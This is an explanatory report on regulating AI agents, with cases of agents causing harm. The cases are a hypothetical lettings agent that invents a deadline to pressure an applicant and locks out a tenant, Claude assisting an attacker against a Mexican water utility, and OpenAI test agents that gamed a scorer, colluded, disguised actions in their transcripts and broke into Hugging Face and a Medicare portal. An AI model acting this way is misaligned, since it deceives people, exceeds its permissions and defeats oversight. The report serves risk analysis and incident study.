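# AI Agents That Act in the Physical, Digital and Cognitive Domains: What They Mean for Risk Assessment and Regulation

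## How agents act in three domains, and how oversight is divided

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can send an email, change a record, place an order and carry on from there. Companies started marketing such systems in earnest in late 2024, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as already widely used to produce software, conduct business and handle everyday personal tasks.

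Regulators and risk assessors have mostly dealt with products that have a known use, belong to one industry and operate while a person watches. An AI agent can change computer systems, move machines and influence people within a single task, faster than anyone can review its actions. Whether existing oversight fails or is only strained depends on how agents work and on who monitors which part of what they do.

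### The parts of an agent

Social scientists used the term "agent" long before AI agents existed, in studying principal-agent problems, where an insurance agent or a broker acts for a client on incomplete information and may unintentionally serve that client badly. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) place AI agents in the same position, as intermediaries between a person or organisation and the network, but in far greater numbers.

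Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text that takes in text and generates a continuation. The model can only generate text, so a second, ordinary program, called the wrapper, carries out the actions. The wrapper gives the model a written goal and a list of tools with descriptions, such as tools for searching a database, sending an email or paying an invoice. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details to fill in. The wrapper then runs the tool, using credentials (the passwords and keys that show a bank or a building system that the caller is authorised), and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the wrapper reaches a limit on time or money. Because the model keeps nothing from one run to the next, the wrapper also saves notes and brings them back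 later, and these serve as the agent's memory.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, write the agent loop as one line of code: `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. They also rank systems by how much control people keep. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's text. At the second, the model picks between two branches of a program, and at the third, it picks a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, which they call the multi-step agent, people decide what functions exist and the system decides which to run, when and how. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code, and people keep no control. They want developers to stop before that level because they think the risk to people grows as people give up more control.

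That conclusion comes from a review of products and earlier literature, not from an experiment, and the ladder measures autonomy but not reach. An opinion piece, *Africa's AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*, addresses reach, arguing that a weak model with broad permissions may create more risk than a strong one inside a sealed test environment. It recommends that owners list what each agent can read and change, whom it can contact, which payments it can start and how long it can run without review. As long as an agent stays within its permissions, that list is a better guide to the possible damage than any measure of the model's ability.

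In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, stocking it and setting prices to make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues retell it, the agent was competent at finding suppliers for speciality drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. At one point it proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version, placed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The loss built up over weeks of actions rather than from any single output, and many of those actions would have looked reasonable on their own.

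### Three domains, and where the division comes from

An agent can affect three domains. The physical domain includes machines, vehicles, buildings, infrastructure and bodies. The digital domain includes software, data, accounts and networks. The cognitive domain is what people believe, decide and feel pressured to do. A cross-domain action is a chain of actions that starts in one domain and has its effect in another.

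Writers on agents often use only two domains. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, refers to digital and physical environments, though he also counts influence among the features that set agents apart. The threefold version closely resembles a scheme from American military thought. Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001), in *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, divided war into a physical domain, an information domain and a cognitive domain located in the minds of the participants. They used the scheme to trace how a commander's decision is made and carried out. The commander learns of an event on the ground through sensors and reports, interprets it in light of training and experience, and makes a choice. That choice is sent out as orders and ends in physical action. Official doctrine followed in the 2006 edition of *JP 3-13*, the US forces' manual on information operations, which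 added a description of an "information environment" with physical, informational and cognitive dimensions.

The division for AI agents clearly parallels the one in that manual, but the resemblance does not show that it came from there, and the manual was not the first to draw the division. The middle domain also differs. Alberts and colleagues put communications networks in the physical domain and kept the information domain for what passes along them, whereas the digital domain of an AI agent includes the networks.

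The military scheme also lends the three domains little authority today. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that a new manual replaced *JP 3-13* in 2022 and defined the information environment by social, cultural, linguistic, psychological, technical and physical factors instead of the three dimensions. The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13* uses human, information and physical dimensions. According to *Information Sphere*, neither the US Defense Department nor NATO has an official definition of a domain. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* reports that Spain and Poland have recognised a cognitive domain, but argues against the idea, partly because military planning is already complex enough. The three domains are therefore worth using only if they help identify harms that a shorter list would miss.

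The three domains overlap in predictable places. An electronic lock receives a digital command and moves a physical bolt. A letter is sent as data and influences its reader's mind. A physical act can also put pressure on someone, as when a landlord turns off a tenant's heating, and the Congressional Research Service notes that attackers may launch cyberattacks for their psychological effect. A workable rule is to classify an act by where its effect occurs, and to accept two domains when there are two. People can also influence agents, as the employees at the vending machine did when they talked the agent into discounts. The cognitive domain always concerns people, whereas *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognition" for the agent's own capacities, so its term "physical cognition" means a system's ability to reason about its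 surroundings.

### One empty flat

A hypothetical housing association, a non-profit landlord with a few thousand homes, runs an agent that screens applicants, messages tenants, pays contractors and adjusts heating and door locks. On Monday, a housing officer tells the agent that Flat 14 will be vacant on Friday and gives it the goal of letting the flat again within a week.

The agent opens the waiting list, scores sixty applicants on income and rent history, and ranks them. It books a painter and pays the deposit. Then it writes to the top-ranked applicant. Notes in its memory show that letters with a deadline got faster replies, so it tells her that others are waiting and that the offer lapses at six that evening. She accepts without seeing the flat. At noon on Friday the agent cancels the outgoing tenant's door code, issues one to the painter and turns the heating down to the minimum that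 keeps the pipes from freezing.

But the outgoing tenant had agreed with the caretaker by telephone to stay until Sunday, and nobody entered the agreement in the database. He comes home on Friday evening and cannot open the door. His belongings and medicine are inside.

The chain started in the digital domain, with a ranking and a payment. It moved into the cognitive domain when a woman accepted a home under a deadline the agent had made up, and ended in the physical domain with a man on the pavement. No tool malfunctioned, and the agent had permission for every step. An officer reviewing any single step, except perhaps the letter, would probably have approved it.

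### The usual model of oversight

Most schemes for overseeing AI require a list of a system's uses, an assessment of those uses before release, supervision by an authority with knowledge of the field, and a person in charge while the system runs. In *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, Signé and Yee Amezaga discuss how agents strain this kind of oversight. Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account of their article, describes traditional oversight as a sequence of development, procurement, deployment and review of outputs.

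The supervising authority can be a sector regulator or a body enforcing a horizontal law. A sector regulator is responsible for one industry or one kind of harm, such as finance, road vehicles or data protection. It knows its own area well but offers little guidance outside it. A horizontal law applies to a technology in every sector. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which defines an AI system broadly enough to include most agents. A horizontal law closes gaps between industries, but applying it still requires knowing what a system is for. The AI Act assigns risk levels largely by a system's intended purpose, which is the use stated by its provider, the party that develops and supplies it.

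Sector regulation would divide oversight of the week's events at Flat 14 among several regulators. The scoring of applicants would fall to whoever enforces equality and data-protection law. The letter might interest a consumer authority, the payment a financial one, and the lock and the heating a housing or building-safety regulator. Each would see only its own part, but the harm came from the sequence of actions, for which no particular regulator is responsible.

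Human oversight, the arrangements that let a person understand, correct or halt a system's actions, is supposed to catch what the offices miss. The risk framework of LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI assessment tools, applies the usual model to agents almost unchanged. It scores the use case before deployment, then requires human approval before irreversible actions such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. In theory, this would have saved the tenant if the list had also included door codes and the officer had called the caretaker before approving the change. But an agent that manages thousands of homes would produce such requests all day. As Huxiu notes, granting permission in very small steps cancels the efficiency that made the agent worth having, while broad permission leaves room for it to act in ways nobody expected.

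### Three assumptions, and the case for leaving them alone

The usual model rests on three assumptions. Critics of current regulation tend to treat these assumptions as obviously false, so they are worth stating as claims that evidence could support or refute.

The model depends on knowing a system's use in advance. An assessor can examine a use such as "lettings correspondence" because someone has written it on a form. Gardhouse and colleagues read the AI Act as resting on a similar unstated assumption, that a system has clear bounds at deployment and a fairly stable risk afterwards. An incident counts against the assumption if the harm came from actions that nobody could reasonably have listed beforehand. If the system did a listed job badly, the incident is evidence of a poor assessment and doesn't count against the assumption.

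It also assumes one sector. The claim fails where a chain of actions crosses the boundaries between authorities and no authority can see enough of the chain to act. Several laws applying at once is not enough to refute it, because businesses normally operate under several laws.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, argue that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with systems that decide at machine speed. That is plausible, but it mixes up cases where the damage is complete before anyone could have responded with cases where people had hours or days but were not looking or had no means of stopping the system. The case of the man outside Flat 14 is of the second kind, because the cancelled code sat in a log from noon until evening.

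There is a reasonable case that the assumptions hold well enough, because most agents today do narrow digital work. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes their promise as navigating the web in several steps, filling in forms and linking applications. The rise in accuracy that Huxiu reports for 2025, from 12% to 66.3%, is for tasks on a computer. The field guide *AI Agent Governance* notes that sceptics of rapid economic change point to how little AI systems can do physically. An agent that completes claim forms for one insurer has one use and one main regulator, and its errors can wait in a queue until a clerk checks them.

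Existing law already binds the deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority. Gardhouse and colleagues list agency law, contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and labour law among the fields that agents touch. In many countries, a landlord who locks out a tenant breaks the law, even if software cancelled the door code. According to HackerNoon's *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (2026), the voluntary framework that Singapore's media and technology authority published in January 2026 similarly adapts existing principles to agents instead of replacing them, and treats most of the risks as familiar ones in new forms. For example, a model that used to invent a fact may now call a tool that does not exist.

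The legal argument in this case is stronger than the argument about narrow digital work. Turning down a boiler over a network takes no more dexterity than filling in a form, so the clumsiness of robots does little to limit the risk once a building's controls are online. An owner can also widen an agent's permissions in minutes, long after the risk assessment is finished. Somebody will have to answer for Flat 14, but a claim for damages comes after the night on the pavement and requires someone to reconstruct a week of small steps. Defenders and critics of existing law agree on more than they seem to, but they differ over whether anyone can see such a chain of steps in time to interrupt it.

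## The Monterrey water utility: from office computers towards pumps and valves

Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey is the public body that supplies water and removes sewage in the Monterrey metropolitan area of northern Mexico. It is a large operation whose crews dealt with 21,311 reported faults in a single month, according to Info7's *Registra AyD 98% de efectividad en atención de reportes en agosto*. Like other utilities, it has office computers for email and records, and operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

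An office can install an update overnight and restart whatever breaks, but a treatment plant has to keep running. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that unexpected traffic or odd commands can disturb a delicate process, so engineers cannot freely update or even test these systems. Utilities therefore try to keep the plant network separate from the office network, with only a few gateways passing data between them. In January 2026 an intruder in the Monterrey utility's office network used Claude to survey it, and Claude found one of these gateways, but the attempt to get through it failed.

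### The intrusion

The utility was one of many targets in a campaign that Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, described in a blog post on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit's researchers concluded that a small group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records.

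Parts of this are disputed. N+'s *SAT Rechaza Ciberataque Con IA* reports that Mexico's tax authority checked its logs and found no sign of illegitimate access. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it had announced $61 million of investment a week earlier, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. The findings about the water utility are somewhat better supported, because a second company examined the files, though it got them through Gambit.

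That company was Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. Its analysts examined more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the attacker and each company's AI models did. After getting into the office network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence on it. Claude mapped the network, wrote the attack tools and revised them when they failed. The main program it wrote was 17,000 lines long. OpenAI's models processed the collected data and produced structured reports in Spanish.

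During the mapping, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway. The attacker had not asked it to look for one, and had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude correctly identified the gateway as a route towards OT, rated it a valuable target and noted that a single password protected it. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords for an automated login attempt. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control systems.

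Accounts differ on how much of this Claude did unprompted. On the download page for *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos says the AI started developing an access path without being asked. On another page, beside an advert for its security platform, Dragos goes further, claiming that the AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted" industrial control systems. But according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the attacker was looking for data to steal, learned of the gateway and then told the model to attack it. The safest reading is that Claude noticed the gateway by itself and that a person wanted the attack. Claude chose its own steps within tasks that the attacker set and, in a sense, oversaw, which makes it an agent with a good deal of human involvement.

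### What the evidence supports

There is good evidence that AI sped up the work. Claude identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network, and a basic program for controlling compromised machines became fully functional within two days. Dragos notes that this kind of mapping usually takes people considerably longer. But it had no comparable intrusion without AI to measure against, so the amount of time AI saved is an expert's estimate.

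There is also a good case that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, at least to find a target. An attacker who did not know what an industrial gateway was reached the login page of one. The techniques were old and publicly documented.

The files contain no evidence of autonomous sabotage, and no pump or valve moved. Dragos was careful about this in its analysis but less so in its advertising. SecurityWeek reports that the company does not currently see AI independently attacking industrial systems. The OECD's incident monitor, whose entries are AI-generated, still lists the case as an incident rather than a hazard. Its entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, gives the data theft as the reason. That seems right, but the entry therefore records a digital harm, while the reason to worry about Monterrey is a physical harm that did not happen.

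### Whether scarce engineering knowledge still protects plants

Serious damage to factories and waterworks is rare, even though many people would like to cause it and controllers have accepted commands from strangers for years. One explanation is that few attackers know which command would break the machine. Help Net Security makes this argument from a roundup by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached the machinery.

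In one of its cases, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration systems forced open valves in one at an Israeli food producer. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding. Another case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, whose makers evidently did not understand waterworks. The part meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file, and an error made the program delete itself before it got that far.

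At Monterrey, Claude supplied some of the knowledge that the attacker lacked: enough about networks and industrial software to recognise an industrial gateway. Wrecking a water system also takes knowledge of water systems, such as which sequence of valve movements would burst a main. Because the passwords held, nobody found out whether Claude could supply that too. The view that Monterrey is where the protection starts to fail therefore goes a little too far.

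Even so, the case fits poorly with an older prediction. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that using machine learning to model industrial processes would make good attackers better without helping less sophisticated ones. At Monterrey, a language model helped a newcomer to industrial systems, though language models are a different tool from the one CSET had in mind.

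In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models went further than in the Monterrey case. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the testers built an isolated copy of a factory network with real controllers and a robotic arm. They gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. The models met all eight attack goals, and in one run a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting among the control systems in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action beforehand.

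The test shows that models can reach machinery, mostly through default passwords and the devices' own means of communication. Moving an arm takes far less knowledge than ruining a production process. One model came closer to showing engineering knowledge when it worked out from network traffic that a device was a protective relay, which cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety.

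Stuart Madnick, an engineering professor at MIT, offered a rival explanation in 2024. In NBC Los Angeles' *‘Cyber-physical attacks' fueled by AI are a growing threat, experts say*, he argued that attackers lacked a sufficient motive, since attacking infrastructure is close to an act of war. He did not think the knowledge was out of reach, because his own team had already made motors and pumps burn in the laboratory. Recent attacks weaken his argument about motive. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut a British power plant for four days, according to Help Net Security. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that the damage was modest, mostly changes in water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water. That fits the idea that attackers lack know-how more than motive, although attackers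 who wanted only a small disruption would have produced the same result.

### The August warning and the October tests

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. The agencies report in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against poorly protected controllers. The scripts let attackers read and change a controller's memory and programs. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies believe AI has greatly reduced the time and expertise such tools require. They list equipment damage and safety incidents among the possible effects of the attacks.

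The advisory does not say that any of this has happened through the AI-written scripts. It describes the activity as "likely" reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and it names no attacker. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*, the link to Iran comes from outside experts. Press coverage sometimes conflated the scripts with the water disruptions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) refers to an attack on US water systems with an apparent AI-generated script, whereas Help Net Security wrote in October that nobody had publicly attributed the water disruptions to AI, which matches the advisory better. Attackers can also succeed without AI. According to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies believe to be linked to Iran has been getting into exposed controllers since at least March, using the vendors' own configuration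 software.

The advisory doesn't measure how well AI models do this work. In October the cybersecurity company Frenos published tests of one part of it, the planning. It tested six leading commercial models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the open-weight models were American and two were foreign. Frenos told each model the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to turn this into a sequence of steps, and the researchers checked in simulation whether the sequence would reach the goal.

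Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives the total as 16,980 tests, made up of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The success rates for planning, as Key4biz lists them, vary enormously:

| Models | Success in planning |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
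| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The 90% figure describes only three of the ten models, and they worked from information that a real attacker would first have to find. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown a model choosing a target or carrying out an attack without human direction. It withheld the models' names, so a utility cannot tell which products to worry about. Yeni Şafak takes the gap between commercial and open-weight models as a sign of differences in safeguards, but the low-scoring models may simply be worse at planning.

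Frenos also separated coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. Coverage matters more in an office network, where an attacker can often fail and try again. But Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points out that even a failed attack on an industrial system could interrupt essential operations, so an unreliable plan can still do harm.

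The Monterrey intrusion and the Frenos tests cover different parts of an attack. At Monterrey, Claude found the target, but the attempt to get in failed. Frenos supplied the target and the way in, then tested what might come next. Neither case includes a model getting into a real control system, so it would be a guess to conclude from them that a full attack would succeed.

### Who could have assessed the risk

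Anthropic and OpenAI were in the best position to know what their models could do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, partly on a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so such abilities could be measured before or around the time of the intrusion. Providers had also identified the risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses models lowering the barriers for malicious users, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a category for cyber offence.

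A model provider can see what a customer asks, but it cannot easily tell whose network the customer is in. A security team checking its own systems makes many of the same requests as an intruder. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that GPT-4.1 had analysed and summarised content from the compromised systems, and called such work "inherently dual use". El Ágora's *Hacker utiliza IA para robar datos del Gobierno mexicano* (2026) reports that the company had said in February that its systems detected attempted misuse and refused the attacker's instructions. Both statements can be true if the models refused requests to attack and accepted requests to summarise. OpenAI and Anthropic both banned the accounts involved.

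The utility could see that a single password protected a gateway reachable from its office system. It needed no forecast about AI to find that weakness, and good passwords were enough to stop this attempt. The number of people who might try would have been harder to estimate. Dragos observes that far more attackers know office systems than industrial ones. An assessment that counted only the industrial specialists would have been reasonable a few years ago but too low by January 2026, without any change at the utility.

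A water regulator can compare many utilities and require minimum protections from all of them, if it has the power. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require water utilities to take basic cybersecurity measures, but rescinded the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, according to Axios. Even with that power, a water regulator could not see what a new AI model can do or what its users are asking for.

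A cyber agency sees attacks across sectors and can notice that the same method has been used at a dairy and a power station, but it mostly learns from attacks already under way. The August advisory came about seven months after the Monterrey intrusion. Its measures are advice to the owners of controllers, many of whom lack the staff or money to act quickly.

Assessing this risk properly in January would have required combining the provider's knowledge of its model with the utility's knowledge of its gateway. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories proposed a step in that direction when they asked AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents, along with funding and training. Axios notes that the signatories set no deadlines and committed no money. The help would also arrive after an incident had begun.

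## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare: how long people took to find out

In two other incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during the company's own tests without being asked to, unlike at Monterrey, where a person wanted the attack. One target was Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The other was a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both break-ins did modest damage. They are unusually well documented, so it is possible to compare how fast the agents acted with how long people took to notice, work out who was responsible and tell those affected.

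### A weekend at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents used an improvised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

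The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes a simpler motive, which was to steal solutions. The first account seems more likely, since many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

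At 04:35 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, one of the company's servers returned confidential settings, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the message board. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this phase, and over 90% of them joined quickly. The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

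Hugging Face detected the incident through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday at the earliest, about two days after the first leak. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which presumably was not the case that weekend.

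Hugging Face's staff then used AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work as if it were an attack, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. By 16 July the company knew a great deal about what the agents had done but not whose they were, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

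OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. It had the agents' logs but did not know that the intruder was its own. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff started shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this discovery as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, but nobody connected the two companies' evidence until they shared it with each other.

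OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In the five days before that, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The alarms before the attack

OpenAI had received warnings well before 19 July. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a shared server crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff had a rebuilt server running within hours. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

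OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realize at the time that the messages between agents were significant. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The technical part of detection worked. Alarms went off two weeks before the attack and again six days before it, and people looked into both. They seem to have treated the second as a server problem. They repaired the server and told its manufacturer about the flaw. OpenAI now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning, and believes the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but someone would still have had to decide that the alert justified stopping a test,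 which nobody did on 27 June.

The independent report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is little help in explaining why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, because OpenAI's own investigation and response were outside its scope. OpenAI is the only source on that question. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

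An agent's transcript can also be inaccurate. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The disguises were minor, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Still, anyone reconstructing an incident from an agent's transcript should check it against records that the agent could not change, as Hugging Face could with its server logs.

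### Twelve weeks at Medicare

The Medicare incident happened before the one at Hugging Face but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal.

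The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions anyway. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it reached information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

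Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search its old records, which covered billions of test and training runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company wrote to the agency about a "security vulnerability" at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September.

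The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's page for such tip-offs, *Report a cyber security system risk*, tells people not to use it for cyber-attacks and directs them to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. OpenAI had better contacts, including Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

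Staff found the email on the afternoon of 11 September during a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Signals Directorate and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he announced it on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained of OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

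### Minutes against weeks

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). They ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night. On 11 July, the busiest day, there were 7,677, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. These are the combined rates of many agents working in parallel.

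The times below follow from the timestamps that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Information Age give.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | |
| Malicious upload to first leak | 3 minutes |
| First leak to credentials on the message board | 26 minutes |
| First command to control of several server groups | under 13 hours |
| First leak to Hugging Face's public notice | 5 days |
| First leak to OpenAI linking the attack to its agents | 9 days |
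| **Medicare** | |
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record to its email | at least 29 days |
| Email to first reader | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| Email to the Signals Directorate | 5 days 15 hours |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Breach to public announcement | 97 days |

Nobody could have intervened in the three minutes between the upload and the leak. But the agents then took more than eleven hours to run their first command on Hugging Face's servers, and a responder on duty that Saturday might well have closed the security hole in that time. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's claim, from its timeline, that attackers can test more routes and replace failed ones sooner, so ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm. This claim is more modest than saying machines are too fast for people.

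At Medicare, the agent's speed hardly mattered. It had finished months before anyone read the email, so faster notice would not have prevented anything it did. But the delay left a flawed portal online for 88 days, and OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least the last 34. Anyone else could have found it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has claimed that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the true figure is fifty times higher, or about 21 days, 34 days is too long to leave a known flaw online.

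Slow notification is also an old problem that has little to do with AI. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the country's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them, the agency took 50 or more days to notify the regulator after becoming aware of the breach. By that standard, OpenAI's four weeks look ordinary and the agency's five days in September look quick, though telling a cyber agency about a flaw is simpler than assessing a breach of personal data.

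### Who had a claim, and who had a right to be told

Hugging Face needed to know whose agents were in its systems. Its customers and partners did too, because Hugging Face had not finished checking whether their data was affected and had promised to contact them as required. The police also needed to know, because they had a report of a crime by an unknown attacker. OpenAI found that its agents had also used outside accounts and a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, so the owners of those accounts and that application had reason to be told as well.

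In Australia, more organisations had reason to be told. Services Australia had to fix the portal, and the Signals Directorate had to find out whether the agent had got any further. The Institute of Health and Welfare had an interest because the agent had tried its systems first. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests and monitors models, was the obvious place to ask what sort of agent this was. It was told on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. That afternoon, before it was told, a representative of the responsible minister had asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, and suggested doing so soon because people would ask when it had been told.

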